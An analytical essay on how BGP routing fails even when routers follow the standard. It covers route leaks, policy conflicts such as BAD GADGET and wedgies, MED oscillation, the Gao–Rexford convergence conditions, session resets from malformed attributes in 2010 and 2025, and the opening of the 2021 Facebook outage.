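Cloudflare caused the third leak itself. Its Miami data centre had been forwarding some traffic in IPv6, the newer address system, to one in Bogotá. An upgrade made this unnecessary, so on 22 January 2026 Cloudflare's automation removed the Bogotá addresses from the export policies of a router in Miami. *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* (Herdes and Strickx, 2026) shows the policy before and after the change.

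Each affected rule had made the router announce a route if its prefix was on the Bogotá list and the route was of the type "internal". The automation deleted the condition about the list, which broadened the rule to cover any internal route. Deleting an entry from the list would have narrowed the rule instead.

The remaining test was also much weaker than its name suggests. On this make of router, "internal" covers every route that arrives from another router in the same network, even if that router originally learned it from outside. For example, Facebook's owner Meta is a peer of Cloudflare, and Cloudflare's routers shared Meta's routes with one another across the company's backbone. The Miami router had always counted these routes as internal, but it did not announce them because they were not on the Bogotá list. When the list condition disappeared at 20:25 UTC, the router announced Meta's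 prefixes to Lumen, one of Cloudflare's providers, which passed them on. The same happened to all the IPv6 prefixes that Cloudflare shared internally.

These routes were real and no more specific than they should have been. Lumen probably preferred them because they came from a customer. Traffic for other networks then flowed into Miami and congested the link to Atlanta. Cloudflare's firewalls followed a sound rule, which was to accept only traffic for Cloudflare's own services and customers. They therefore discarded the rest, about 12 gigabits per second at the peak, instead of letting it continue by a longer route.

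Cloudflare's network team began investigating 15 minutes after the leak began. At 20:50 an operator restored the old settings by hand and paused the automation, which ended the leak after 25 minutes.

The Miami router complied with the BGP standard and with its settings as written. It broke only the export custom, by announcing peers' routes to providers and other peers. This is a weak form of compliance, since the settings did the opposite of what the operators wanted. The automation is harder to classify because it ran as programmed, but Herdes and Strickx call its behaviour a bug. They say that Cloudflare is fixing it and adding a check for empty or faulty policy terms. The outside networks that used the leaked routes followed the standard and their own settings.

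### How much operator error explains

MAI forgot a filter, Allegheny passed on routes it should have kept, and Cloudflare's engineers approved a bad change. *BGP security in practice* (Anderson, 2002) argues that a protocol is worse if one party's misconfiguration can seriously harm another. Anderson was replying to a contributor to the NANOG list, who had argued in 2002 that operator errors reveal little about routing as a system, just as a pedestrian who sees a red light and walks into the road anyway doesn't show that the rules for crossing are broken. Anderson noted that pedestrians also look for moving cars, so that somebody else's mistake does not kill them.

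The errors explain why each leak started, but they explain much less about its size, because most errors of this sort have hardly any effect. Mahajan, Wetherall and Anderson (2002), in *Understanding BGP misconfiguration*, found that only one misconfiguration in 25 affected connectivity. In the 2019 leak, networks responded differently to the same initial error. Levy's data show 20 networks that took the false Cloudflare routes directly from Verizon, including Sprint, Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom. AT&T, NTT and Telia, which are of the same rank, do not appear. The largest backbones all connect to each other directly, so if one of them offers a route with another further along the path, something has gone wrong. AT&T, NTT and Telia all refused such routes, and Cloudflare's traffic with AT&T showed no disturbance.

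A missing filter could also be counted as an operator's error, in which case a larger leak simply involves more errors. This argument is somewhat persuasive for Verizon and less so for the 20 networks beyond it. In the debate that followed the leak, Holly (2019), in *Re: CloudFlare issues?*, called the optimiser "only the trigger" and blamed Verizon's failure to filter. Tom Beecher, a Verizon employee speaking personally, agreed that Verizon should have had protection but objected that nobody yet knew whether a filter had been missing or had failed. The 20 other networks accepted routes from a major backbone under settings that had worked the day before. If this was an error, operators across a large part of the internet were making it all the time without any visible consequence.

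Operator error explains the 2026 Miami leak better than it explains the other two. That leak lasted 25 minutes, as long as Cloudflare's bad settings were in place. In 1997, MAI had disconnected itself completely after 45 minutes, but its routes were still appearing on other networks' routers that evening. Bradner concluded at the time that the bad routes were the trigger, and that the basic problem was whatever kept them in circulation after their source had gone.

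## Routing policies that conflict although nobody has made a mistake

The leaks of 1997, 2019 and 2026 all started with somebody's error. Routing can also fail to settle on stable routes when every router works and is configured exactly as its operator wanted. Each network ranks its routes without knowing how the others rank theirs, and it may be impossible to satisfy all the rankings at once. Varadhan, Govindan and Estrin first described the problem in 1996, with policies that kept BGP routes changing forever.

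### The stable paths problem

Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002), in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing*, reduced BGP to what matters for this question. Their model has three ingredients:

- A graph in which each node is a network and each edge is a link. Node 0, the origin, is the destination that all the others want to reach.
- For every other node, a set of permitted paths to the origin, which are the paths that the networks' filters let through. The empty path, which means having no route, is always among them.
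- For every node, a ranking of its permitted paths. The empty path comes last, and two paths can tie only if they start with the same neighbour.

A path assignment π gives each node u one of its permitted paths, π(u). A node can only extend paths its neighbours are using, so its choices are the permitted paths that go from u to a neighbour v and then follow π(v). The assignment is stable at u if π(u) is the highest-ranked of those choices. It is a solution if it is stable at every node, in which case no router will change its route.

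A solution gives each node the best path available while the other nodes' paths stay the same, but it may not be good for the system as a whole. The model leaves out overlapping prefixes and everything that happens inside a network.

### BAD GADGET

In *An Analysis of BGP Convergence Properties* (1999), Griffin and Wilfong published a small example with no solution, which they named BAD GADGET. Three networks surround a destination. Each has a direct link to it but prefers to go through one of its neighbours, perhaps because that neighbour's link is cheaper or faster. In the version in *Stable Policy Routing with Provider Independence* (Feamster, Johari and Balakrishnan, 2005), the preferred neighbour is the next one clockwise. The networks filter out all other paths.

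| Network | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1-3-0 | 1-0 |
| 2 | 2-1-0 | 2-0 |
| 3 | 3-2-0 | 3-0 |

Suppose that network 2 starts with its first choice and the other two use their direct links.

| Step | What happens | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1-0 | 2-1-0 | 3-0 |
| 1 | Network 3 is using its direct link, so 1 moves to its first choice | 1-3-0 | 2-1-0 | 3-0 |
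| 2 | Network 1 has left its direct link, so 2 loses its first choice | 1-3-0 | 2-0 | 3-0 |
| 3 | Network 2 is using its direct link, so 3 moves to its first choice | 1-3-0 | 2-0 | 3-2-0 |
| 4 | Network 3 has left its direct link, so 1 loses its first choice | 1-0 | 2-0 | 3-2-0 |
| 5 | Network 1 is using its direct link, so 2 moves to its first choice | 1-0 | 2-1-0 | 3-2-0 |
| 6 | Network 2 has left its direct link, so 3 loses its first choice | 1-0 | 2-1-0 | 3-0 |

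After six changes, the routes are the same as at the start, and the sequence begins again.

No assignment is stable, so a different starting point would not help. The direct links always work, so in a stable assignment every network has a route. Network 1 takes 1-3-0 whenever it is available, which is only while network 3 goes direct, so 1 goes direct exactly when 3 does not. In the same way, 3 goes direct exactly when 2 does not, and 2 exactly when 1 does not. If 1 goes direct, then 2 does not, so 3 does, so 1 does not. If 1 does not go direct, the same steps imply that it does. Griffin and Wilfong reached this result by checking all 16 trees that could connect the four networks, which symmetry reduces to six cases.

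The contradiction arises only when the ring has an odd number of networks. With an even number, every second network could go direct and the others could go through them, so there would be two solutions.

In the sequence above, the networks never stop sending updates and changing paths. Data still reaches the destination at every step, because each packet passes from network to network until it reaches one that is using its direct route. But if all three networks switched to their first choices at the same moment, packets would circle from 1 to 3 to 2 and back to 1 until the routers discarded them.

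A human operator in network 1's position might spot the pattern after a few rounds and stay on the direct link, but a BGP router must take the highest-ranked path available. Griffin and colleagues compare routing to a repeated game in which BGP prescribes this single strategy for every player. The only way to change a router's behaviour is to change its ranking.

BAD GADGET looks contrived, as Griffin and Wilfong admit, so they also invented a more plausible network called SURPRISE. Three networks reach a popular website through a good provider, network 4. Each also has a link to network 0, which has a poor connection to the site. If its own link to network 4 fails, each network's backup rule is to go through one of the other two, on the assumption that the neighbour can still use network 4. Routing is stable until the link between network 4 and the website breaks. All three networks then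 lose their good route at the same time and can reach the site only through network 0. Each prefers a neighbour's path through network 0 to its own, so the system has become BAD GADGET.

The administrators in this story were a little careless. One used a wildcard in the backup rule because network 4 was expected to change its number, so the rule also matched paths through network 0. Another was too busy to revise a backup preference after a link upgrade. But each policy does what its owner wanted in the failure it was written for.

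### Why operators cannot check in advance

Checking three networks by hand is easy, but Griffin and colleagues proved that deciding whether a stable paths problem has a solution is NP-complete in general. A proposed solution is quick to verify, but no known method can quickly find one, or show that none exists, in every case.

The proof turns logical puzzles into routing systems. One of its building blocks is DISAGREE, a pair of networks that each prefer the route through the other to their own direct route. DISAGREE has two solutions, since either network can go direct while the other goes through it, and these represent "true" and "false". Each puzzle is a set of clauses, each requiring at least one of three statements to be true. For every clause, the proof adds a copy of BAD GADGET that settles only if the clause is satisfied. The whole system therefore has a stable assignment exactly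 when the puzzle has an answer, and deciding whether such a puzzle has an answer is a well-known NP-complete problem.

Even a system with a solution may not reach it. In DISAGREE, if both networks start on their direct links and always act at the same moment, they both move to their indirect routes, find those routes gone, and move back. This is unlikely to last, because the system settles as soon as one of them acts alone. Griffin and Wilfong also constructed a worse case, PRECARIOUS, which has exactly one solution but can enter a set of states from which no sequence of messages leads to it. They proved that detecting such a set of states is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Deciding whether a solvable system will stay solvable after a given number of links fail is also NP-hard. The 2002 paper left open how hard it is to decide whether a set of policies always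 converges. For systems of simple interacting parts in general, that question is PSPACE-hard, which most computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete.

All of these results concern the worst case, and the policies that operators write may be much easier to analyse. Secrecy is probably the bigger obstacle in practice. In the 1990s, researchers proposed that operators publish their policies in a shared registry for a program to check, but many operators regard their policies as confidential or publish only part of them. Networks cannot easily get round this by querying each other. Levin, Schapira and Zohar proved in *Interdomain Routing and Games* that if each network has only its own preferences to work from, the communication needed to find out whether a stable solution exists can grow exponentially with the number of networks.

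An operator caught in a policy conflict would see a route that keeps changing, but a failing router or a bad cable produces the same symptom. Damping, the rule that sets aside unstable routes, would only make the oscillation run in what Griffin and colleagues call "slow motion", and it doesn't help locate the source. Griffin and Wilfong designed an extension to BGP in which each route carries a history of the changes that led to it. A cycle in the history reveals a policy conflict and identifies the networks involved. Feamster and colleagues note that the extension doesn't settle how those networks should resolve the conflict.

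In a 2003 talk, the internet measurement group CAIDA passed on a warning from Griffin that no single provider would be able to diagnose an accident of this kind, that the repair would take days, and that the world economy would lose billions of dollars. The record is much milder. In 1999 Griffin and Wilfong knew of no instability that a policy conflict had caused, and according to the 2002 paper, nobody knew whether one had. But a conflict would have been hard to recognise, so the lack of known cases is less reassuring than it seems.

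### Stable routes that nobody wanted

Policies can also conflict without any oscillation. Griffin and Huston (2005), in *BGP Wedgies*, describe networks whose routing settles, but in a state that the operators did not intend. Their simplest example involves four networks:

- C, a customer, buys its main connection from P and a backup connection from B.
- B buys its own connection from a larger provider, U.
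- U and P are peers.

C marks its announcement to B as "backup only", so B gives that route a low local preference and will use it only when it has no other. P announces C's addresses to U, which announces them to B. B now has a direct route to C and a longer one through U and P, and it uses the longer one, as C's operator intended.

Then the link between C and P fails. P withdraws its route, U does the same, and B falls back on its direct link to C. B announces this route to U, which announces it to P. All traffic for C now arrives over the backup link, as intended.

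When engineers repair the link, P again has a direct route to C and announces it to U. But U is already using a route through B, and it keeps that route because B is its customer and it ranks customers' routes above peers' routes. U therefore announces nothing new, and B never receives the route through U and P. Traffic from U and B keeps arriving over the backup link until someone intervenes, even though the main link works.

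This is a commercial version of DISAGREE. B and U would each rather reach C through the other. Both outcomes are stable, and the order of events determines which one the networks get. Nobody has made an error, because B did what its customer asked and U followed the normal practice of preferring routes through its customers.

C can see traffic arriving on the wrong link, and in this example it can fix the problem by shutting down its session with B, even though that session is carrying traffic. Griffin and Huston describe a harder case, in which a customer divides its addresses into two halves and uses each provider as the main connection for one half and the backup for the other. A brief failure between two larger networks, neither of which has a contract with the customer, can leave the routing stuck. Resetting any one session does not help. The customer has to withdraw both backup announcements,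 go without a backup for a period it cannot calculate beforehand, and then announce them again.

With two backup providers, the customer may have to shut down both backup sessions at once, although only one is carrying traffic. If the customer resets only that one, the traffic moves to the other backup.

In each example, a single operator can carry out the repair, but the explanation lies in the preferences of distant networks. Griffin and Huston conclude that no single administrator has enough local information to identify the cause or choose the right steps. They also point out that an attacker who could briefly interrupt a session might cause a diversion that lasts long after the session returns.

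They expected such states to become more common as networks added links and finer preferences, but gave no count of real cases. Operators still train for them, for example with BGP Labs' *Resolve BGP Wedgies*, an exercise on what it calls a "pretty standard" arrangement of providers. Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Exploring Multiple Converged States of Network Configurations*, proved that any network with several stable states has a set of critical links whose loss and return moves it from one state to another. To detect such states, they propose disconnecting and reconnecting each link in turn and watching for a new state. The number of trials grows only in proportion to the number of links. The method is certain to work only when a single link is critical, which they say is the usual case. It also requires testing every link or simulating the whole configuration, which nobody can do for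 the internet.

### A real oscillation inside one network

The best-documented persistent oscillation occurs within a single network. *Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) Persistent Route Oscillation Condition* (McPherson, Gill and colleagues, 2002) describes how two ordinary features of BGP combine to cause it.

One feature is the multi-exit discriminator (MED), a number that a neighbouring network with several links to yours can attach to its routes to indicate where your traffic should enter. Routers prefer the lowest MED, but neighbours may use different scales, so routers compare MEDs only between routes from the same neighbour. The other feature is the route reflector. Large networks can't practically have every router exchange routes with every other one, so some routers act as reflectors and pass on only the route they select as best.

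McPherson and colleagues give an example with two reflectors, A and D, and three routes to the same prefix. All three routes have the same local preference and AS path length, so the routers choose between them by MED and then by distance across the network.

| Route | Neighbour it came from | MED | Distance from A | Distance from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | First | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Y | Second | 1 | 4 | 5 |
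| Z | Second | 0 | 13 | 12 |

A learns X and Y from its own part of the network, and D learns Z. Then:

1. A compares X and Y. They come from different neighbours, so the MED does not count, and A chooses Y because it is closer. It announces Y to D.
2. D compares Y and Z. They come from the same neighbour, so D chooses Z for its lower MED and announces it to A.
3. A now has all three. Z eliminates Y because of the MED, and X beats Z on distance. A switches to X and announces it to D in place of Y.
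4. D compares X and Z, chooses X because it is closer, and withdraws Z.
5. A is left with X and Y, as at the beginning, and switches back to Y.

Y beats X on distance, Z beats Y on MED, and X beats Z on distance. This ranking is circular, like the one that disabled the ARPANET, but it arises without any machine dropping a bit. Both reflectors apply the standard correctly to the routes they have. If each always had all three routes, both would discard Y, choose X and keep it.

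The oscillation can continue without any external event, and waiting does not end it, so operators have to change the design. For this form of the problem, McPherson and colleagues recommend making the links between groups of routers count as longer than the links within a group. They regard such design rules as a stopgap and want a change to the protocol, since ordinary settings should not produce an oscillation. They report seeing the condition in practice, but name no operator and give no date. Here, at least, one organisation owned all the routers and could inspect them, which would not be true of a BAD GADGET between separate companies.

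### Local rules that guarantee convergence

Gao and Rexford took a different approach from checking everybody's policies. They looked for rules that each operator could follow without consulting the others, and proved that routing always settles if three conditions hold:

- **Preference.** Every network gives routes through its customers a higher local preference than routes through its peers or providers. Within each of those groups it can rank routes as it likes.
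- **Export.** Every network follows the export custom, announcing routes from peers and providers only to its customers.
- **Hierarchy.** No chain of customers and providers forms a loop. If one network buys from a second and the second buys from a third, the third cannot buy from the first.

The result is that a stable state exists and the routers reach it from any starting point, whatever the order of messages, provided that every router keeps acting. This remains true after any set of links or networks fails.

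The proof shows that the networks can settle one after another. It begins at the destination and works up the hierarchy, taking each network only after all its customers. A network that has routes from customers picks the best of them. Those customers have already settled, and nothing that a peer or provider offers later can outrank a customer's route, so this network has settled too. (A customer that has only a route from a peer or provider does not announce it upwards, so it cannot disturb the choice.)

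The proof then works back down through the remaining networks, taking each one after its providers. None of these networks has a route from a customer, so each must choose among routes from providers and peers. Its providers have already settled. Each of its peers either settled on the way up or has only a route that the export custom forbids it to share. The routes the network can choose from are therefore fixed.

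Real routers do not take turns like this, but the networks still settle, because once every network earlier in the order has settled, the next one settles the next time it acts. The guarantee also holds when links or networks fail, because removing them cannot break any of the three conditions.

The conditions exclude BAD GADGET. Suppose the destination is a customer of all three surrounding networks. Network 1 may prefer the route through 3 to its direct route only if 3 is also its customer. By the same reasoning, 1 must be a customer of 2, and 2 a customer of 3. Each network would then indirectly be its own provider, which the third condition forbids. The wedged network violates the first condition instead, because B, at a customer's request, ranks that customer's route below a provider's.

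The theorem depends on assumptions about how networks do business. Gao and Rexford expected operators to prefer customers' routes because operators already had a financial reason to. They expected a hierarchy because networks usually buy service from larger ones. For example, a national carrier is unlikely to be the customer of a network that covers one city. They suggested that these business practices might explain why the internet had not yet suffered from lasting conflicts. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

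Each operator can apply the preference and export rules on its own, but Feamster and colleagues object that the hierarchy depends on all the contracts together, so no operator can confirm it alone. Checking the hierarchy is still much easier than checking policies. A registry would need to know only who buys from whom, and a program can search that list for loops in time proportional to the number of networks and links, which in 2001 were about 11,500 and 30,000. Any comparable rules for AI agents would need some ordering in place of this hierarchy.

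Real contracts do not always fit the categories. Feamster and colleagues describe a case from 2001, when the provider PSINet ended its peering with another provider, AboveNet. To reach PSINet's customers again, AboveNet bought a connection from a third company, Verio, for those routes only. Under the theorem's conditions, Verio would have to treat AboveNet as a customer and prefer its routes to those of peers, whether or not this suited Verio. Gao and Rexford do allow a network to rank peers' routes equally with customers' routes if the hierarchy still has no loops when peers count as a single unit.

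Feamster and colleagues also found that if every network can rank routes independently and filter them as it pleases, stability is guaranteed only if networks essentially rank routes by length. If the rules allow a network to prefer a path even two steps longer than the alternative, some combination of rankings and filters will keep the routes from settling. But an operator that has to rank routes by length can't choose a longer path because a customer is paying for it, and the Gao–Rexford conditions require that preference.

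## Session resets in 2010 and 2025: routers that followed the error-handling standard

Policy conflicts arise from messages that every router can read. The 2006 BGP standard also has one rule for messages that a router cannot read and another for messages that it finds to be broken. Each rule is sensible by itself, but together they let a single bad message travel far undetected and then disconnect networks that had nothing to do with it.

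### How the two rules combine

Besides prefixes, an update carries attributes, which describe the route. Every router has to understand some of them, such as the AS path. Others are optional, and a flag can mark an optional attribute as transitive. Under the standard by Rekhter and colleagues, a router that does not recognise a transitive attribute should accept the route anyway. If it passes the route on, it must include the attribute and set a second flag to show that some router along the path did not recognise it. Operators can therefore introduce new features without upgrading every router at once. The internet's move to longer AS numbers depended on this rule.

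Under the other rule, a router that detects an error in an update sends the neighbour an error notice and closes the session. It then discards every route it learned over that session, looks for replacements, and notifies its other neighbours of the changes. The reasoning, according to Bortzmeyer (2015) in *RFC 7606*, is that a router that sends a corrupt attribute cannot be trusted.

That reasoning assumes the neighbour caused the error. But a router checks the contents of an optional attribute only if it recognises the attribute, so the neighbour may have forwarded the error without detecting it. Suppose four routers in separate networks, A to D, form a chain, and A announces a route with a malformed transitive attribute.

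| Router | Recognises the attribute? | What it does | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Announces the route to B | Nothing |
| B | No | Passes the route and the attribute to C | Nothing |
| C | No | Passes both to D | Its session with D |
| D | Yes | Finds the error and closes the session with C | Every route it learned from C |

A made the mistake but keeps all its connections, while C followed the standard and loses a neighbour. If C is D's only provider, D loses its routes to around a million prefixes, almost the entire internet, because of a fault in the route to one of them. C also discards the routes it learned from D, so other networks can no longer reach D through C.

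Reopening the session does not help, because C still holds the bad route. C sends it again with its other routes, and D closes the session again. This repeats until somebody removes the route, as APNIC's *Notes from NANOG 89* (2023) explains. The standard includes an optional delay before a router reopens a session that keeps failing, but this only slows the cycle.

A real network also branches. B and C may each have hundreds of neighbours, so one message from A can reach many routers like D and close many sessions.

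Something similar may have happened in the early 1990s. *Large scale BGP failure in early 90's* (Haverty, 2025) quotes a message in which Matt Mathis recalled a test route that made one family of routers lock up. Those routers forwarded the route before locking up, so it reached the whole system. This is only Mathis's recollection, and he was asking whether anybody had a proper record of the event.

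The danger in the standard's error-handling rule was known by December 2008. A contributor to NANOG (2008) pointed out that one bogus attribute could take down every standard-compliant router that supported the new AS numbers, because older routers would pass it on to them. Three months later, *Error Handling for Optional Transitive BGP Attributes* (Scudder and Chen, 2009) proposed changing the rule.

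### A valid attribute in 2010

On 27 August 2010, before anyone had adopted that change, Europe's address registry, RIPE NCC, announced an unusual route on behalf of researchers at Duke University. The researchers were designing a more secure form of BGP, in which routes would carry certificates in long optional transitive attributes. They wanted to know whether existing routers would pass these attributes on. The test attribute was 3,000 bytes long and new to the internet, but the standard allowed it.

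Romijn's *RIPE NCC and Duke University BGP Experiment* reports that, as a precaution, RIPE NCC staff checked the researchers' modified routing software and sent its announcements through a second router program, which would have exposed any violation of the protocol. According to Romijn's *Incident analysis with RIPE NCC tools*, staff expected that the attribute would arrive intact, that some network would strip it off, or that some networks would refuse the route, which would then take another path.

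The announcement began at 08:41 UTC. A bug in some Cisco routers corrupted the attribute as they passed it on. Neighbouring routers detected the corruption and closed the sessions.

The disruption lasted about 30 minutes. RIPE NCC counted a prefix as unstable if its collectors recorded more than 100 updates for it in five minutes. At the peak, almost 4,500 prefixes were unstable, which was 1.4% of the total, compared with less than 0.1% normally. Romijn estimates that the experiment made a further 0.5% of prefixes completely unreachable for a time. The collector in Vienna recorded far more updates per neighbour than any other, perhaps because the region had more of the faulty routers.

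These figures count prefixes, not traffic. A commenter on Romijn's article reported that traffic at the London and Amsterdam exchanges fell by 10–20%. A reply, apparently from RIPE NCC, confirmed a drop of about 100 gigabits per second in Amsterdam, mostly from one large operator. RIPE NCC had left this drop out of its analysis because it could not tell whether the traffic had stopped or taken another path.

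RIPE NCC ended the announcement at 09:08, and most prefixes were back to normal about 20 minutes later. In its first statement, posted to NANOG, RIPE NCC said it had stopped the announcement immediately after discovering the problem. According to Romijn, however, the announcement ended on schedule and RIPE NCC noticed the damage shortly afterwards, which would mean that nobody stopped the incident deliberately. RIPE NCC's own collectors had recorded the instability as it happened, but tracing the cause to Cisco's software required information from the affected operators. Cisco published an advisory the same day.

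RIPE NCC's announcement and the routers that closed their sessions complied with the standard, but the faulty Cisco routers did not. Unlike C in the chain, the Cisco routers had caused the error themselves, so the rule against trusting the sender disconnected the right machines. Closing the sessions still caused a lot of disruption for a fault in a single route covering 256 addresses.

Several commenters on Romijn's article blamed Cisco. A critic in Nextgov's *Researchers knock part of the Internet offline* (2010) agreed that the software was at fault but called it "foolhardy" to experiment on a live network. RIPE NCC changed its procedures so that operators would hear about such experiments in advance, as it reported in *Experimental RIS Announcements* (2010). Advance notice would have helped operators recognise the cause sooner but would not have changed how their routers behaved.

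### Dropping the route and keeping the session

Five years later, *Revised Error Handling for BGP UPDATE Messages* (RFC 7606; Chen, Scudder and colleagues, 2015) changed the rule, making a milder response called "treat-as-withdraw" normal. A router that receives a malformed update removes the routes in it, as though the neighbour had withdrawn them, but keeps the session and all the other routes learned over it. In the chain, D would lose one route instead of a million.

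For a few attributes that don't affect which route is chosen, the router discards only the attribute and keeps the route.

It might seem simpler to ignore the bad message altogether. An earlier draft by Scudder, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Revised Error Handling for BGP UPDATE Messages*, shows why this is unsafe. Networks 1 and 2 each have a direct link to network 3, and each has told the other about its direct route. Then:

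1. Both links to network 3 fail at the same moment.
2. Network 1 switches to the route through network 2 and sends 2 an update withdrawing its own route. The update also contains a bad attribute, so 2 ignores all of it.
3. Network 2 does the same in the other direction, and 1 ignores that update.

The two networks now send traffic for network 3 to each other, and the packets loop until an operator steps in. BGP routers send only changes, so a router that skips a message may keep using a route that no longer exists. Treat-as-withdraw avoids this by removing the old route.

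The revision has drawbacks, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A destination may become unreachable, or reachable only by a worse path, although its route was sound apart from one attribute. If the bad update arrives from another router in the same network, some of the network's routers may drop the route while others keep it, and traffic can loop or be lost for a long time. Chen and colleagues call this "lamentable" but expect it to be rare, and they consider it less harmful than closing sessions. The fault is also harder to notice than a lost session, so they require routers to log the whole malformed message.

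Some errors still close the session. A router can withdraw the routes in a message only if it can read which prefixes the message contains. If it cannot, the old rule applies. *NLRI Error handling* (Decraene and Scudder, 2025) is a later draft intended to reduce these cases.

### 20 May 2025

Almost ten years after the revision, a malformed attribute again closed sessions around the world. Ben Cartwright-Cox, who runs the route-monitoring service bgp.tools, published the most detailed analysis, *BGP handling bug causes widespread internet routing instability*, under the name benjojo (2025).

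At about 07:00 UTC, several ordinary routes began to circulate with attribute number 40, called Prefix-SID. Networks use this attribute internally to steer traffic, and it should rarely appear on the open internet. Its contents were also corrupt and consisted entirely of zeros. What happened next depended on who had made each router:

- **Cisco and Nokia** routers mostly filtered out the attribute without trouble, provided that their operators had set them up for the 2015 revision.
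- **Juniper** routers, which many large carriers use, kept their own sessions open but passed the corrupt attribute to their neighbours. Juniper's documentation says that its error handling does not examine every part of a message.
- **Arista** routers closed the session on which the message arrived. A network with Arista equipment and a provider that used Juniper could therefore lose its internet access.
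- **BIRD**, a program that typically runs on exchange points' route servers, does not support Prefix-SID and forwarded it as an unknown attribute. A route server passes routes between an exchange's members, so that they don't each need a session with every other member. The message therefore reached the members of many large exchanges.

Cartwright-Cox counted about 100 networks with problems and estimated that some lost their connection for up to ten minutes. The bgp.tools collector normally receives 20,000 to 30,000 messages a second, but during the incident it received more than 150,000.

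Operators compared logs in *BGP malformed update/attribute list*, a NANOG discussion begun by Simon (2025). Ryan Rawdon's network had lost 11 of its 12 IPv4 sessions with providers at two sites in Virginia, but only one or two in each of its other regions. John Stitt's network shared a provider with one of its customers. The customer used Arista equipment and lost sessions with two providers, while Stitt's Juniper routers, with error tolerance switched on, lost none. This comparison covers only one pair of networks, but it fits Cartwright-Cox's explanation.

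The last such error in Rawdon's logs was at 07:08:08, just over six minutes after the first. Neither Cartwright-Cox nor the operators identified what ended the incident. Presumably the faulty routes disappeared or somebody filtered them, because the sessions could not have stayed open otherwise.

The source of the attribute is also uncertain. The affected prefixes belonged to several networks, so Cartwright-Cox inferred that a carrier further along the path had added it. Four carriers appeared in every faulty path. The bgp.tools archive also contained clean copies of the same routes that had passed through some of these carriers, which left Starcloud and Hutchison as the likely sources. Cartwright-Cox suggests that one of them may have configured an external session as an internal one.

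### Why the fix did not prevent it

The 2015 revision protects only routers whose makers have implemented it. The 2006 standard remained in force, so a router that closes the session on any malformed update still follows that standard. When Cartwright-Cox reported in 2023 that two attributes could make Extreme Networks routers close sessions, the company replied that a reset under the 2006 standard was "proper" and that customers without the revision had chosen to do without it. The draft successor to the 2006 standard, by Rekhter and colleagues, does not list the 2015 revision among the documents it would replace, so the revision would apparently remain separate.

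Even where manufacturers had implemented the revision, operators often had to switch it on. In June 2023, a small Brazilian network announced a route with an attribute for an unfinished feature. Juniper routers with default settings, which left the revision off, closed their sessions, and the carrier Colt was among those badly affected. In *Grave flaws in BGP Error handling* (2023), Cartwright-Cox first called the attribute corrupt, but a reader later explained that it was apparently valid and that the routers' support for it was incomplete.

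Cartwright-Cox then tested products from several makers by sending them random attributes. The attributes first passed through a router running BIRD, so the products received only faults that could get through an ordinary router. The tests found flaws in products from Juniper, Nokia and Extreme, and in two open-source programs, FRR and OpenBGPD. Both programs had adopted the revision, but each still closed sessions over one attribute.

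OpenBGPD's flaw was in its handling of Only to Customer (attribute 35), which routers use to reject leaked routes. This repair for one routing problem became a source of another in October 2025, when members of MICE, an exchange in Minnesota, found malformed copies of the attribute arriving from the exchange's route servers (MICE, *v6 on rs1/rs2 fubar?*, 2025). One member wrote in the same thread that a router had sent the error notice that closes a session, although error tolerance was on.

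The vulnerability note by Snoke (2023) had officially warned of the flaws 20 months before the May 2025 incident, and Stitt believed it was the reason for switching on error tolerance. Other operators were slower to update. One with affected Arista switches was running software version 4.29.7, and version 4.29.8 handled certain malformed attributes differently. Nobody in the discussion knew whether the newer version would have helped.

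Better adoption of tolerant error handling would not have fully solved the problem, because a router can tolerate a corrupt message without harm to itself and still forward it to its neighbours. Cartwright-Cox criticises Juniper for this, since those neighbours are likely to be customers of the network that forwarded the message.

### Tolerance and strictness

Herrin (2023), in *JunOS/FRR/Nokia et al BGP critical issue*, argued for closing sessions. If distant routers "did their best" with a broken route, its owner might find it very hard to learn why some networks could not reach it. A closed session forces an operator to act. A reply in NANOG (2023) recommended dropping the announcement and logging the problem instead.

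Herrin is right that tolerance can hide a fault, because the route's owner cannot read a log entry on a stranger's router. But a reset often alerts the wrong people. In May 2025 it alerted operators whose own equipment and providers had not created the attribute, and even with their logs and a large archive, the search for its source ended with two suspects. Haas (2026) similarly objects in *BGP Attribute Escape* that closing the session penalises the router that passed the route on, which may not have created the fault.

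Strictness would work better if every router recognised every attribute. A's immediate neighbour would then reject the bad message, and only A would lose a session. But operators would have to upgrade all routers before anyone could use a new feature, which is impractical with tens of thousands of separate owners. If every router instead applied the 2015 revision fully, the bad message might still travel, but routers would lose only a few routes and hardly any sessions. The worst results come from a mixture like the one on the internet in 2025, in which some routers forward the bad message a long way and others disconnect when it arrives.

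The evidence therefore supports keeping sessions open, and most of the remaining dispute is about how freely routers should forward attributes they do not understand. A network could accept only attributes on an approved list, but Haas warns that such lists are a burden to maintain and could block useful additions such as Only to Customer. Haas and Scudder (2025), in *BGP-4 Path Attribute Filtering Capability*, propose that neighbours tell each other which attributes they do not want, with Prefix-SID among those refused by default. They admit that this hampers new features, but point out that some operators already filter attributes indiscriminately. Routers would still accept any attribute that nobody had marked as unwanted, which would let new features spread but would also let through an experimental attribute that exposed an unknown bug, as Duke's did in 2010.

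## Facebook 2021 and Optus 2023: protective rules that fired everywhere at once

Parts of a network follow many rules to protect themselves or their neighbours. For example, a router closes a session over a malformed message or disconnects when it receives more routes than it can safely hold, and a server stops announcing itself when its connection looks faulty. These rules work well as long as the rest of the network can take over. At Facebook in 2021 and at the Australian telephone company Optus in 2023, the same condition reached every machine that followed the rule, so they all withdrew at once and nothing was left to take over.

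### Facebook's name servers

Facebook's backbone is a worldwide fibre network that connects the large data centres holding users' data to smaller facilities where Facebook's network meets the internet. A request from the app goes to the nearest small facility and crosses the backbone to a data centre, and the response returns the same way. The small facilities also house the name servers that answer DNS queries for names such as facebook.com. Other networks find these servers through BGP announcements.

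On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, Facebook's staff issued a command to assess available backbone capacity, but it took down every connection in the backbone. Facebook (2021) explained in an engineering report the next day that an audit tool should have stopped the command but had a bug. When Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, asked about the tool, the company had nothing to add, so the exact command and the bug are still unknown.

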